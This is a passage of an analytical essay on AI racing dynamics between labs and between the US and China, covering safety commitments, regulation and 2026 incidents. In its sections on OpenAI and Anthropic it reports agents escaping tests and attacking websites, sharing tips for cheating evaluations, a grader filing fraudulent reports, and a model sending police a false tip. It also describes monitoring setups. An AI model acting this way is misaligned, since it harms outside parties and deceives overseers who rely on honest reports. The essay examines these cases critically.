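But the result concerns information about capability. A team in the model always knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and OpenAI did not. The four cases it published in mid-October had all happened in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. News of such failures can make a team more careful, and the model does not include this effect.

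The model also leaves out harm that occurs before the race ends. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and it happens all at once, whereas the accidents of 2026 were small and came early enough to learn from. The model also assumes that a disaster harms everyone equally. OpenAI lost very little when its agent spent a stranger's money, so a real developer has less reason to prevent minor harm. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter pointed out that teams need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal hostility and vaguer information as refinements.

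### How the race entered American policy

The teams in the model could belong to any company or country. In Washington the rival is China, and Transformer traces the alarm to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon used that alarm to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told senators in 2018 that if they restricted uses such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website run by opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

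Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but California passed a narrower safety law, SB 53, the following year, so the argument did not stop regulation for good.

Rivalry with China had more effect on the federal government. President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's order on AI safety reporting on his first day in office in January 2025. David Sacks defended the decision, saying the order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". In July the White House published an action plan called "Winning the Race", which called for removing barriers to innovation (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The plan's first line described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for a conference when the plan came out. A Chinese participant told one meeting there that this line made things very hard for people in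 China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Transformer discloses an interest here. Its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's export controls and has close links with Anthropic. The article is easier to trust on this point because it names the funder among the groups that promoted the race. Its account of China's aims also rests on public documents. China's AI Plus programme does not mention artificial general intelligence, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 refers only to exploring ways to develop it.

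Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, accepts that the United States and China are competing but not that either will win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he wrote that the race has split into several contests over the best models, computing power, the standards other countries adopt, and AI in factories and weapons. American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, but China could lead in robots and cheap models. He expects each country to lead in some areas, and wants Washington to engage with Beijing on the risks they share. If he is right, a developer that stops for a month to fix a safety problem loses a month's progress in one of several contests, but does not lose the whole race.

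### If falling behind is the danger

The strategists who disagree with Kahl worry about geopolitical power as well as sales. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that countries that fall behind in AI will be "dependent on foreign technology and vulnerable to coercion". The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), a security think tank, describes the technology race as a struggle over who organises the world order, in which Beijing uses every tool of state power to favour its own companies. On this view, if America slowed AI development for safety, the world could end up with powerful AI built by a government that Americans trust less, possibly with fewer precautions.

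This is a serious argument about the long run. If China would take fewer precautions than the United States, an American lead is a safety measure. The model can represent this fear, because a high *e* can reflect a sober judgement about what a rival would do if it won, rather than spite.

The argument is weaker against a particular precaution, because its strength then depends on how much time the precaution takes and how long the lead is. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening export controls. The true gap is probably somewhat longer because American companies have unreleased models. The paper also notes that America's monopoly of nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A short lead leaves less time to be careful, but it is also poor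 evidence that winning the race would secure lasting dominance.

A safety failure can also make a country lose the AI race. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power will go to the country that uses AI throughout its economy with the public's trust, and that China may already be years ahead in doing so. People are less likely to trust and adopt American technology after an American AI agent has broken into a government website.

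### What OpenAI found, and when

In July 2026 AI agents broke out of OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and slowed its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had slowed a release because of cyber risks before. A White House official confirmed that the company had told the administration voluntarily.

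According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company extended its monitoring, and software now watches the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors, and admits to "great cost and delays".

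OpenAI stopped profitable work during a boom, ahead of its competitors, although no regulator forced it to and no investor refused it money. This is strong evidence that rivalry does not make correction impossible. The delay was short, though, and by mid-October Astra was the company's flagship.

OpenAI was much slower to tell the public. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming site, and used it as a message board to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI knew about this for weeks but kept quiet while it dealt with the criticism over Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. After researchers published the evidence, the company said that the case resembled ones it had already shared and that the industry had no standard for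 disclosing such things. There was indeed no standard, but any large developer could have proposed one earlier.

Disclosure then came quickly. On 17 September OpenAI published six cases under a new framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). A week later outside researchers found attacks that were not on the list, including some on Australian government sites (Nolan, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, 2026). One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reported that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations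 receive warnings*, 2026). By 16 October its public list had 19 cases.

OpenAI found most of the cases months late because it had monitored only the work it thought riskiest, and it chose to publish the wiki case late. Competition may help explain the limited monitoring, since a developer that skips monitoring has more computing power left for research, as the racing model predicts. But Reuters attributed the late publication to embarrassment, which a company with no Chinese competitor would also have felt.

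Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, offers a technical explanation for the behaviour. Training rewards whatever the grading program accepts, so an agent that cheats undetected becomes more likely to cheat again. The grader's mixed marks for the hospital data fit this explanation. The grading software also needs checking, because on 6 October one of OpenAI's own AI graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

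Anthropic disclosed similar trouble on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Officers treated it as spam, but they called the two months Anthropic took to find and report it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

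In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to both companies. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The race argument evidently did not protect the companies from investigation by a federal agency, even under an administration that had promised to remove barriers. The commission is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. Deception is usually easiest to show when a company has broken a public promise, so the investigation may lead developers to promise less.

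### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic had begun to weaken its safety commitments before the subpoenas arrived. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the change the policy's most significant update so far. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page.

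Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning. If one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore divides its plans into measures it expects to take whatever anyone else does, such as its existing protections against misuse for biological weapons, and recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to follow alone. An appendix lists what it will do in three situations:

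| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall precautions, delaying if necessary |
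| A competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These terms closely resemble the behaviour of the leading team in the racing model, which is careful when it is far ahead and cuts its precautions as the gap closes. The table has no entry for a close race against a careless competitor, the situation in which the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the table does not cover, but that leaves the decision with the company when it would be under the most pressure.

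The conditions could also help. If several developers committed to matching careful competitors, each could be careful without fear of losing ground, provided it could see what the others were doing. Public information makes the race safer here because it concerns precautions. The policy names no country, and Anthropic's closest rivals are American. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

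Both companies have since slowed down without meeting anyone's conditions. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If Asia Society's estimate is right, six weeks is between half and two-thirds of the American lead over China. Anthropic was by then publicly traded, and its share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading. One morning's trading is only weak evidence that investors do not always punish caution.

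Amodei still opposes stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and adds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because America's lead is much shorter than that, he wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China, and a return to cautious racing if they fail. The main question is how long it would take to learn to control superhuman AI. If it takes a few months, the United States can use its lead to work on safety and remain ahead, but if it takes a decade, no lead is long enough and the two countries can manage their rivalry only by agreement.

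### Who left

Rules inside a company depend on staff who insist on them, and both companies lost some in 2026. By mid-August OpenAI's head of ethics, head of safety systems, chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams had all recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The departures alone do not show that any of the four left in protest. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, giving as his reason that the company's culture was "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

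In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years, though he considered current models low-risk. Days later Amodei published the first of his essays on slowing down, and within hours the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks the timing was convenient, since slower progress at the frontier protects the companies already there. That suspicion is reasonable and a good reason to have somebody else enforce the pace. But by delaying, Anthropic loses time against OpenAI as well as against newcomers.

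An employee who resigns can tell the public what they saw, but can't report on what happens inside the company afterward. In October, Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. If they all did, the companies would lose the people most likely to notice another incident like the wiki, and the monitors and embedded assessors would have fewer allies inside.

### Governments as brakes

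Rivalry can also lead a government to ask for slower research. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

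A method for breaking codes is dangerous mainly because an enemy might use it, so in this case fear of a rival was a reason for caution. But the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to keep a weakness secret when the public would benefit from having it repaired. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If Chinese researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses, pausing the research delays repairs without preventing an attack.

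China's official position on AI risk has also changed. On 3 November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. The same month an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an explosion in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has long described the party's view of AI as practical and economic, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

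An essay is easy to publish, and the planned standards have not yet stopped a training run. Provincial officials have had good reason to ignore Beijing's warnings about overbuilding, and a Chinese strategist might be glad to encourage American caution. Binding rules that delayed a leading Chinese model would be much better evidence of restraint. Still, American opponents of regulation usually assume that China would never restrain itself, and the essay gives some reason to doubt that. Transformer noted that earlier in 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

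### Would a bust make AI safer?

In June, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, in which "the only constraints are financial and physical". If that were right, a funding bust would be the best available way to slow them. The subpoenas and voluntary pauses since then show that other constraints exist, but money may still be the strongest.

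A bust would slow development, since developers would have fewer chips to train on. It might also leave fewer developers. In the racing model, with capabilities public, moderate hostility (0.5) and µ at 2, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 45 per cent to 23 per cent. But companies fighting for survival may care more about beating each other. If hostility also rose to 1, the chance would be 42 per cent, and almost all the benefit would disappear.

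Precautions also cost money. Suppose a developer can afford 120 units of computing, and uses 100 to run its agents and 20 to monitor them. If its budget falls to 90, it can run 75 units of agents with monitoring or 90 without. Monitoring takes the same share of computing as before the bust, but a company close to bankruptcy will find it much harder to refuse the extra 15 units of agents. Safety research is also vulnerable because private funders want to own the results, as Babina and colleagues found, and nobody can own the benefit of an AI that does not attack other people's websites.

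A bust would also come at an arbitrary time. It starts when lenders stop expecting profits, which could happen while models are harmless or years after they have become dangerous. It would also slow American developers more than any Chinese developers that state banks kept lending to. With an American lead of only two or three months, officials in Washington might then relax whatever safety rules they had.
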